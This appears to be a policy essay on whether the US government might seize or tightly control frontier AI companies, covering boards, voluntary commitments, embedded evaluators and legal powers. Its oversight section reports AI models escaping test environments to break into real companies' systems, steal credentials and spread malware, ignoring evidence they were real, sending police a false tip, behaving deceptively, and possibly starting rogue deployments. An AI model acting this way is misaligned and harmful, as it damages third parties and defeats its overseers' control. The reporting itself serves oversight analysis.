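Officials may need only to make requests, since they have little reason to seize a company that always does what they ask. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, describes a system in which the White House says what it wants and the companies are too cautious to refuse. He doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic would sue and endanger their plans to go public, or that Meta or xAI would risk their relations with the administration. He thinks the arrangement is probably unconstitutional but "surprisingly sturdy".

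This is a serious objection to predictions of nationalization, but it does not show that light-touch oversight can last. If no board dares to refuse the government's requests, oversight is no longer light-touch. The objection also assumes that companies will keep complying as the requests become more expensive. Giving officials early access to a model costs a company little, but abandoning a line of research or withholding a flagship product for a year could cost it billions, and its shareholders might then prefer a lawsuit to compliance.

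Milder measures could also prevent harsher ones. Leicht worries that if AI development outruns the government's understanding of it, officials will only be able to let a company carry on or shut it down. He wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies and report to the government, partly so that officials can intervene more selectively. If he is right, better information would make company control last longer.

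### Whether a government could take over

Legal obstacles aside, a government would find it easier to seize an AI company than to run one. Aschenbrenner estimates that the core of a national project would be a few hundred researchers. They could resign and take their knowledge of how to train the next model with them. The Cairo Review makes this point about China, whose government has far more power over private firms. A nationalized laboratory that lost its best people could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing capacity.

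The companies also depend on private deals for cloud computing, chips and energy, and on sales to other businesses. A direct takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability and intellectual property that the government could not settle quickly. Leicht warns that even a clumsy oversight regime could crash the stock market. Some of the harm would fall on officials themselves. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported in June that White House restrictions had cut off some of the government's own users.

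The government is also short of expertise. Leicht credits the NSA with some ability to evaluate models and CAISI with talented staff, but thinks the government as a whole lacks the people to investigate incidents or oversee a frontier developer. Several departments also want to run AI policy, and if one builds a strong team but another is put in charge, the first may be reluctant to give up its experts.

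The government is trying to catch up. In October, the NSA's new Super Intelligence Security Center and other agencies issued guidance on handling AI incidents (NSA, 2026). But the models are improving while officials prepare. The Super Intelligence Force gave itself 120 days for its first round of work, slightly longer than METR's measure takes to double.

These difficulties count against ownership much more than against a veto. Officials need far less knowledge to delay a launch than to build the next model. They can also act through the few large cloud companies that most developers rely on to train and run their models. The Cairo Review suggests that these companies may become quasi-regulators, since Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to a weakness in Fable 5. Another commenter on the LessWrong essay thought that officials could quietly approach a company with a very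 capable model and propose to work together. Officials would then depend on the company's existing staff instead of having to replace them.

A government might still act too late if it starts paying attention only when a model can already do AI research by itself. Another commenter argued that by then the methods, the chips and somewhat weaker models could be so widespread that taking over the leading company would gain the government perhaps a year. Officials would have a better chance of acting in time if models disrupted the economy some time before they could design their own successors.

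The same problem already exists on a smaller scale with open-weight models, which anyone can download. No order to Anthropic or OpenAI can recall a copy running on private machines in another country. Barnett and Scher expect highly capable models to become openly available on the current path. If an open model matches the frontier after a few months, controlling the leading companies delays the spread of a dangerous capability by only those months.

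The delay can still be valuable because defenders can use it to patch their systems, which was the purpose of Mythos's limited release. Officials who wanted more than a delay would have to control chips or the publication of weights, which would involve many more firms and countries. Open-weight models therefore weaken the case for taking over a company, but they also give officials a reason to extend control beyond that company.

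### China, lobbying and the midterms

Fear of China has held back regulation because officials worry that any delay at home helps a rival. The same fear could equally justify a government takeover of AI companies. Aschenbrenner wanted a national project partly to pool American researchers and chips and to keep Chinese spies out. The effect of this fear depends on whether officials expect government control to slow American AI or speed it up. A takeover looks risky while private American companies lead the world, but leaving them alone might look riskier if Chinese developers overtook them or stole a major model.

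Light-touch oversight also has a diplomatic advantage. Barnett and Scher think it alarms China less than an openly military project would, so Beijing feels less pressure to race or to sabotage American work. Heavier control could also help the Chinese competitors that officials fear. According to the Cairo Review, if Washington can suddenly withdraw an American model, foreign governments and businesses have a reason to choose Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can switch off.

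Inside the United States, companies have money and allies to help them resist government intervention. Leicht describes a still-influential faction in Washington that wants AI to develop as fast as possible and would oppose an aggressive intervention. But the November 2026 elections weakened the industry's position. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January 2027. The news outlet Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while those favoring safety rules did well. It thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

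The result does not show public demand for the state to run AI companies. Transformer found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Candidates talked about lost jobs, utility bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects hearings and subpoenas, which committees can use to extract documents and testimony from companies without the president's agreement.

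The midterms therefore increased the pressure for disclosure and binding rules more than for a takeover. They may have made a takeover less likely in the short term. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to fund a national project, and a Democratic Congress has little political reason to give a Republican president control of the country's most powerful technology. A severe attack or accident could overcome that reluctance, as Covid overcame opposition to enormous spending in 2020.

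### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these forces interact. Suppose that for each generation of models, a government compares the harm its control would prevent with the cost of that control. Under company control, today's models (generation 0) cause an expected loss of 10 units, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. The expected loss doubles with every generation.

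Officials can impose mandatory testing, which removes 30 percent of the loss and costs 20 units per generation. They can instead take full control, which removes 50 percent and costs 200 units per generation in lost talent, lost investment and slower progress. Moving from testing to full control costs another 180 units per generation and removes a further 20 percent of the original loss.

| Generation | Expected loss under company control | Loss that testing prevents (cost 20) | Loss that full control prevents (cost 200) | Extra loss prevented by moving from testing to full control (extra cost 180) |
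|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 20 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 40 | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| 3 | 80 | 24 | 40 | 16 |
| 4 | 160 | 48 | 80 | 32 |
| 5 | 320 | 96 | 160 | 64 |
| 6 | 640 | 192 | 320 | 128 |
| 7 | 1,280 | 384 | 640 | 256 |

Testing becomes worthwhile in generation 3, when it prevents a loss of 24 at a cost of 20. Full control becomes worthwhile only in generation 7. It would be better than doing nothing from generation 6, but a sensible government would already be testing by then, and switching from testing to full control in that generation would cost another 180 to prevent another 128 in losses.

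Testing thus postpones the takeover by only one generation. It removes a fixed share of the loss, but the rest keeps doubling until it exceeds any fixed cost. The instability argument is most persuasive here, because a moderate measure can work as intended and still not be enough for long.

The result changes if the cost of full control also grows. Suppose it starts at 200 and doubles with each generation. In generation 0, full control costs 200 and prevents a loss of 5. In generation 6, it costs 12,800 and prevents a loss of 320. The cost is always forty times the benefit, so full control is never worthwhile. Testing is still worthwhile from generation 3 onward if its cost stays at 20, and the government could keep testing indefinitely while the companies decided what to release.

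More generally, let the loss multiply by *g* in each generation and the cost of full control by *c*. Compared with doing nothing, full control pays in generation *n* if

(*g* / *c*)<sup>*n*</sup> > 40,

where 40 is the starting cost of 200 divided by the starting benefit of 5. With a doubling loss and a fixed cost, this first happens in generation 6. If the cost grows by half each time, it happens in generation 13. If the cost grows as fast as the loss, it never happens.

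Some obstacles to a takeover only delay it. If open-weight models and inexpert officials halved the share of the loss that each measure removes, all three thresholds in the example would come just one generation later. To block a takeover permanently, such obstacles would have to grow with every generation, as they might if open models kept closing the gap with the frontier.

The harm a government takeover could do is a more lasting obstacle, and it could plausibly grow. As more businesses depend on a model, a botched takeover would do more damage, and losing ground to China would be more dangerous if AI mattered more to military power. But the risk of researchers resigning, a major one now, might shrink if models came to do most AI research themselves. Nobody has measured these risks well enough to say whether they are growing faster or slower than the losses from leaving companies in control.

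Real officials also have to infer the expected loss from tests, intelligence and incidents, so they may act too late or overreact. A major attack could raise their estimate overnight by as much as it would otherwise rise over several generations, and lead them to skip testing altogether. A long period without incidents could make them hesitate even if the danger had passed the threshold.

The instability argument therefore works only if the losses that control could prevent grow faster than the costs of control, and officials recognize this. Even then, it gives more reason to expect the government to tighten control in steps than to take ownership. In the example, mandatory testing becomes worthwhile four generations before full control does. Full control also doesn't have to involve buying the company. A government that could block releases and decide how a company used its chips would hold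 most of the power it wanted, even if private investors still owned the shares.

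## Can company boards and voluntary promises do the work of oversight?

Company boards and voluntary promises can provide some oversight. Light-touch oversight is safe only if the company notices a danger, reports it accurately and is willing to lose money over it. In 2026 the leading developers usually reported serious incidents soon after discovering them, but they took months to discover some. OpenAI also held back a model that failed the company's own tests. This record affects whether light-touch oversight lasts, because officials who stop trusting a company's reports have a reason to demand more control.

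### How long the companies took to notice

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems while practicing on fictional targets. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises had noticed that the test machines were connected to the internet.

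One model took login credentials and user data from a company and deleted some of its records. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and also got into a security company's infrastructure. A third broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations before it published its account, and neither had noticed anything.

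Anthropic began its search on July 23, found the three cases within a day, started notifying the victims on July 27 and told the public on July 30. But the earliest case dated from April, and the search missed a fourth intrusion, from January. That one went unnoticed for about seven months, until Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. It was disclosed on September 9, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

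Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have taken even longer. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorized actions.

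Some lapses occurred outside hacking exercises. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic described the overall impact of this and similar actions as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in an automated filter related to chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

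Anthropic says in its defense that it looked for the intrusions before any victim complained, and that the models pursued their assigned tasks without hiding what they did. It also found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three main intrusions. Those safeguards were off because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. Testing this way is reasonable, but it makes the period before release unusually dangerous, at a time when almost no one outside the company can observe the models.

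### Whether their reports were accurate

In July, Anthropic thought the intrusions were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. It reasoned that the models had been wrong about their surroundings because their instructions described a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but stopped attacking only when it was given unambiguous proof.

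The company concluded that its models had ignored inconvenient evidence and acted recklessly, and that its pre-release audits had not detected misalignment this severe. In a simulation based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but for six weeks an official relying on its first account would have thought that better network settings would fix most of the problem. Outsiders could do little to check that account because the company had kept most of the records private to protect the victims.

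Reports about gradual change are harder to get right than reports about break-ins. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Faster progress would leave officials less time to examine each model before the next one arrived.

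In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

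In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR separately estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

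With that much uncertainty, nobody can reliably tell a speedup of just under two times from one of just over two. Anthropic's public wording suggested that the threshold had not been crossed, while its private estimate put the odds close to even. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the exact speedup was hard to determine.

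In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that outside scrutiny helped.

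### Whether a company will hold a model back

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI made the decision without any publicly known government order.

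This is good evidence that a company can stop a launch, but weaker evidence that it will do so against its commercial interest, because businesses don't want to buy an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The delay also lasted only weeks, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. A harder test would be a reliable, profitable model that could help a few customers do enormous damage, with no safer replacement for a year. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April came closer, although the company could still sell the model to selected partners.

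Companies also write the thresholds that are supposed to restrain them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects a company to change or sidestep its threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if it technically hasn't. On this view, thresholds seldom override a company's judgment, so the quality of that judgment matters more than the text.

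Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that holding back releases is enough. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on November 24 that many at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Internal tests had shown that some of these models were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic responded that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

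Anthropic's last point matters because a company can shelve a product and keep using the model for its own research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected them to become more able to do so within months as capabilities advanced. Decisions about release don't address this danger, and a board might not hear of it unless it asks about internal use.

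### Who can overrule an executive

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business and can remove them, although it owns only about a quarter of the shares. The foundation's safety committee can also halt a release. OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025 after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. At the time, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, so they were largely supervising themselves.

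A board's legal power over an executive may be useless if the staff and investors side with him. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. A board that wanted to stop a launch worth billions of dollars would face some of the same pressure, even though it wouldn't have to fire anyone.

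The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. They don't approve individual models, so if they disagreed with a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which is slow compared with a product launch. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

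Google and Meta have ordinary corporate boards, but a few people control the votes that elect them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes at Google's parent, Alphabet, and could overrule its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and is also its chief executive. Meta's directors can question him or resign, but other shareholders can't replace him against his will.

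Directors have some legal reason to monitor serious risks. In Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, shareholders can sue directors who made no good-faith effort to monitor a risk central to the business. In 2019, the state's supreme court allowed such a suit to proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell over a deadly listeria outbreak. But directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, and those who studied a danger carefully and then accepted it would usually be safe from such a suit.

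A stock market listing adds pressure both for and against keeping safety promises. Because a company can be liable for misleading investors, Anthropic's wording about the acceleration threshold carried more legal weight in its filing than in a blog post. But public shareholders also expect growth, and a long pause would affect the share price the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit. Only shareholders, not the people a model might harm, can sue to enforce that balance, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth.

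### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

The most systematic test of voluntary commitments covers the eight that the Biden White House obtained in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies on each, using only what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every item and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

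The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7), Microsoft (73.3), and Amazon and Meta (66.7 each). Nvidia scored 50 percent, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13.3. Five of the six companies that signed the Accord in September 2026 are in this group, and the sixth, xAI, had not made the 2023 commitments.

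The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and eleven scores of zero. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a program against insider threats. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The highest average, 92.2 percent for labeling AI-made images and audio, is inflated because companies that made no such products passed automatically.

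A company can score zero without breaking its commitments, which required publication on only one of the eight subjects. It may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but customers want that information anyway.

Wang and colleagues see a design flaw as well as poor performance, because the White House had created no way to check whether companies kept their promises. They recommend precise commitments that suit each kind of company and that the public can verify. The Accord does better on timing because it sets deadlines for appointing auditors, but it doesn't require companies to publish their findings. Supporters of the White House commitments valued their speed and flexibility, according to Transformer's *AI companies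 are falling short on their promises to the White House*. They hoped officials could learn from the commitments before writing binding rules, which Congress has still not passed.

### Why companies find it hard to slow down, alone or together

Suppose five equally strong companies each contribute a fifth of the danger from new models. A company that pauses for six months loses that period's new sales but removes at most a fifth of the danger, and less if its customers and researchers move to the other four. Its board could believe that the industry is moving too fast and still conclude that pausing alone would achieve little. If all five paused, none would fall behind the others.

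This is why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. Anthropic says it supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to the pace of frontier development. Verification matters because each company would gain by secretly continuing while the others waited.

Antitrust law makes that coordination risky. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could look like an agreement to limit supply. Companies may not be able to defend the agreement by claiming that it protects the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defense from a society of engineers, which had argued that its ban on competitive bidding prevented dangerous construction. A company can still legally slow down on its own, and competitors can jointly ask the government for a law that slows them all.

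On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) notes that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Public statements are weak proof of a secret deal, but companies that lose an antitrust case pay triple damages, so their lawyers have reason to discourage even cautious discussions.

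Amodei and Altman may be talking about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can share test methods or warnings about dangerous behavior without limiting what anyone sells. An agreement on release dates or the size of training runs would be much harder to defend under antitrust law. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would reduce the risk of prosecution, but customers could still sue.

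The Defense Production Act offers companies stronger protection by giving them a defense against antitrust claims over voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. If companies used it to agree on a slowdown, officials would have to help write the agreement and monitor the meetings. Boards can therefore restrain their companies separately with little government involvement, but the safest legal way to do so together gives the government a larger role.

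### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who don't answer to a company's executives can catch some of what the executives miss or play down. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does and to publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members also got company equipment and workspace.

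OpenAI, which had used outside testers since GPT-4, announced its own arrangement in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each company's terms determine how much the public can learn.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What the company can do to their findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report (October 20) | The internal version of the report | Veto or redact the review; Anthropic did neither |
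| METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic (November 5) | Internal data and interviews, but not the unreleased models themselves | Redact non-public information |
| METR's six-person team at Anthropic (announced October 15) | Almost what employees can see | Require narrow redactions, with no veto |
| Four assessors at OpenAI (announced in November) | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

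Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older terms in the first of these reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but didn't change their conclusions. METR had much better access for the acceleration study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. This let them compare the private and public versions of the risk report, which no outside reader could have done.

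Readers still have to take much of the study on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk and indicate where redactions mattered. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious safety argument as well as a commercial one, but it would justify hiding the evidence outsiders most need. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions in exchange for getting the study and urged Congress to subpoena the full version.

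METR has some protection from financial pressure. It took no payment from Anthropic for the study, though it received free use of the company's models. In August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its access is less secure because each company can decline to renew it. Leicht worries that evaluators will grow too friendly with the companies they evaluate, especially while those companies can choose whether to have evaluators at all. He also complains that developers have given invited evaluators only six days to investigate an incident. Anthropic's agreement with METR on its 2026 intrusions allows more time, with an initial eight weeks and an option to extend.

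Embedded evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

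The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company that holds dangerous secrets needs rules about who may share them, even with a trusted evaluator. But the three researchers wrote that they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If their colleagues think that speaking frankly with METR could get them fired, OpenAI's four assessors will learn less than their formal access allows. Anthropic's agreement on the intrusions addresses this problem by permitting employees to share confidential information with METR.

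## Which existing powers could the US government use to take control?

US officials who lost confidence in a frontier developer could use existing laws, written for other purposes, to cut off its foreign users, make it prioritize military work, or stop buying from it. Taking over the company and running it would be much harder. No federal statute explicitly lets officials forbid a release because a model is dangerous. Two members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July 2026 amid calls for such a power, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

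| Power | Model's release | Model's weights | Computing capacity | The company itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Indirectly, by taking capacity or setting untested conditions | Doubtful | Yes | No seizure; can finance willing firms |
| Export controls | Foreign users only, unless the company can't tell who is foreign | Yes, if they go abroad or to foreign staff | Chip exports | No |
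| Emergency economic powers | Some foreign dealings | Some foreign transfers | Some foreign cloud customers | Can freeze foreign interests |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | No | No | No | Cuts off defense sales |
| Clearances and contract terms | Only what the government buys | Copies used in classified work | Only what the government buys | Can require changes in management |
| Patent secrecy orders | No | No | No | No |

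### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the Korean War law behind the 2023 reporting duty. Title I, its most coercive part, lets the president give defense contracts priority over a company's other work. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, compares this to jumping a queue, because the government gets the same product as everyone else, but sooner. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software.

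A priority order could delay a launch without forbidding it. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips for serving customers, and the Pentagon places an order that needs 60,000 of them. The company might have to postpone releasing a new model because it would have too few chips left to run it for the public.

Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper. On a broad reading, officials could use it to assign a data center's capacity to a military project or a rival developer. But they have barely used it since that war, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization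 Act of 2026* (2026), before rationing a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption.

Whether Title I of the Defense Production Act lets officials demand changes to a model depends partly on whether the changed model counts as a new product. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model without the contract terms that restrict its use, the government could argue that it was buying the same model on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it doesn't sell that version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government in this dispute. An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because the regulations normally let companies refuse orders for things they don't supply. The government could reply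 that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

The other parts of the Act are less forceful. Title VII lets officials demand information, so a president could quickly require companies to report training runs again. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies, which could pay for new computing capacity. It can also give the government part ownership of a willing company, though a pending House bill would limit such investments.

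Most of the Act expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. The Congressional Record (2026) contains the clause that moved the date from September 30, and the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) confirms that Trump signed the bill on September 2. The Act could lapse again. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025.

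When the Defense Production Act lapses, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, though they can arguably place orders under old ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. A few sections never expire, including the one that protects companies from antitrust claims over government-sponsored agreements. The House bill, which a House committee approved 41 to 0, would extend the rest to 2031 but limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. The new limit might not restrain a president much, since he can declare a national emergency himself.

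### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive civilian technology abroad. Commerce usually does this through published rules, but it can also privately notify one company, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, that a particular transaction now needs a license. It has used these letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, including sales by Nvidia, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

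Those letters typically concerned particular buyers, but the one behind the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models covered foreign nationals everywhere. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls that breadth unprecedented. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Americans also lost access, but only because Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality at scale.

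Officials have a strong legal case for controlling the export of model weights, because weights are the technology itself and sending them abroad is much like sending a blueprint. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States can also count as exporting it to that person's home country. An order covering weights could therefore prevent some of a developer's foreign researchers from working on its best model.

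Export rules are harder to apply when people use a model through a website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users send prompts and receive answers but never see the weights or source code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that the mere possibility of accessing technology doesn't count as a release.

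The government could reply that competitors can extract some of the technology by training their own models on millions of answers, a practice called distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them. The essay concludes that the legal basis for the June letter was novel and uncertain. A legal technology company challenged the letter in court on June 23, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

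The rules also contain an exception for published software. A developer that has posted its weights publicly could argue that nothing is left to control. Export controls are therefore most useful before such a release, or against models that stay on a company's servers.

### Emergency powers, purchasing and patents

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury already uses the law to restrict some cloud services to Russia. Officials might use it to cut off particular foreign customers or freeze a foreign investor's stake, but they couldn't use it to confiscate an American-owned company. The law also exempts "informational materials", and a developer could argue that a model's answers qualify. In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck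 down most of Trump's emergency tariffs, which made ambitious uses of the law riskier.

Officials can also punish a company by limiting its sales to the government. Defense procurement law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an adversary might use the supplier's product to sabotage or spy on them. The Pentagon must first decide in writing that exclusion is necessary and that milder steps aren't reasonably available, and it must notify Congress. The Pentagon can also make its contractors exclude the supplier from that work. A 2018 law gives other agencies a similar power, usually after the company has had a chance to respond.

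Lawfare reported that the Pentagon turned to this designation against Anthropic in February 2026 after apparently dropping a threat to use the Defense Production Act. A designation can cost a company a lot of business, but it does not limit what the company may release.

Classified contracts give officials more influence over how a company is run. A contractor's facilities and senior managers need security clearances. If foreigners have too much influence over the company, officials can insist on changes, such as giving foreign owners' votes to approved American trustees. Courts rarely second-guess a decision to refuse a clearance. Contracts can also determine how the military uses a model. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts. A company can avoid these conditions by declining the work.

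Patent law gives the government the least control over AI companies. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can order an inventor not to disclose an invention described in a patent application if publication would harm national security. An order lasts for a year, and officials can renew it. But developers usually keep weights and training methods secret rather than patenting them. A secrecy order could stop a company from publishing a patentable chip design, but not from launching a model.

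### The steel seizure

The main constitutional precedent on government takeovers is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1952. During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a strike for April 9 because the steel companies refused to raise wages without a large price increase. President Harry Truman feared that a shutdown would leave troops short of weapons, so on the evening of April 8 he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills.

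Little changed inside the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them on the government's behalf, and the union called off the strike. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and said Congress could overrule him, but it took no action.

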